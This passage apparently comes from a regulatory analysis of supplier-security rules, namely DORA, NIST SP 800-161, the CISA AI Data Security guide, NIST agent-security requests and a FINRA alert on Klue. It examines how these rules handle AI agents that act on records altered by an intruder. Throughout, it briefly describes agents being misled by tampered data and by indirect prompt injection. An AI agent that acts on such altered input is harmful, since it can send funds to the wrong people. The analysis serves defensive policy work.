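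DORA treats data alteration as a kind of incident, but its articles on suppliers don't mention AI agents. They also don't specifically require a provider to keep earlier values, list the records an intruder may have changed, or limit the text it sends to agents. If the agreed service levels cover only speed and uptime, a provider could argue that it didn't have to report a false account number, because the error affected neither. A bank can close this gap by adding a service level for data integrity.

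NIST's SP 800-161, revised in 2022, is a guide to managing security risks from suppliers. US federal agencies use it and can write its controls into their contracts, but it is otherwise voluntary for private companies. Two of its controls are particularly useful here. One covers tracking the provenance of systems, components and associated data, and the other covers agreements with suppliers on notice of compromises. Neither specifically covers an agent that reads a changed record and acts on it minutes later.

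In May 2025, CISA (the US cybersecurity agency), the NSA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK published *AI Data Security*, which covers data used to operate AI systems as well as to train them. It warns about maliciously modified data and recommends tracking provenance, checking hashes and using digital signatures. Hashes and signatures suit a fixed training dataset better than a live company record, which may already be false when the vendor signs it.

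In January 2026, NIST's CAISI asked companies and researchers how to secure agents, including against indirect prompt injection, and Perplexity replied with advice on agents with different permissions. In February, NIST's cybersecurity centre sought comments on how to identify agents and control what they may access. This work could lead to standards, but requests for comment create no duties. Better identification would also do little to protect agents from false records, since the invoice agent could prove its identity and still read the wrong account number.

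FINRA says its Klue alert creates no new legal requirements, although brokerage firms' existing duties still apply. It advises firms to find out whether they or any of their critical vendors use Klue, which extends the check to fourth parties. It also advises them to revoke Klue's tokens and review how they handle security incidents at suppliers. It recommends searching for suspicious addresses, unusual requests and large numbers of queries in a short time. Some of these searches might turn up an edit by chance, but the alert contains no advice to compare records with earlier copies.
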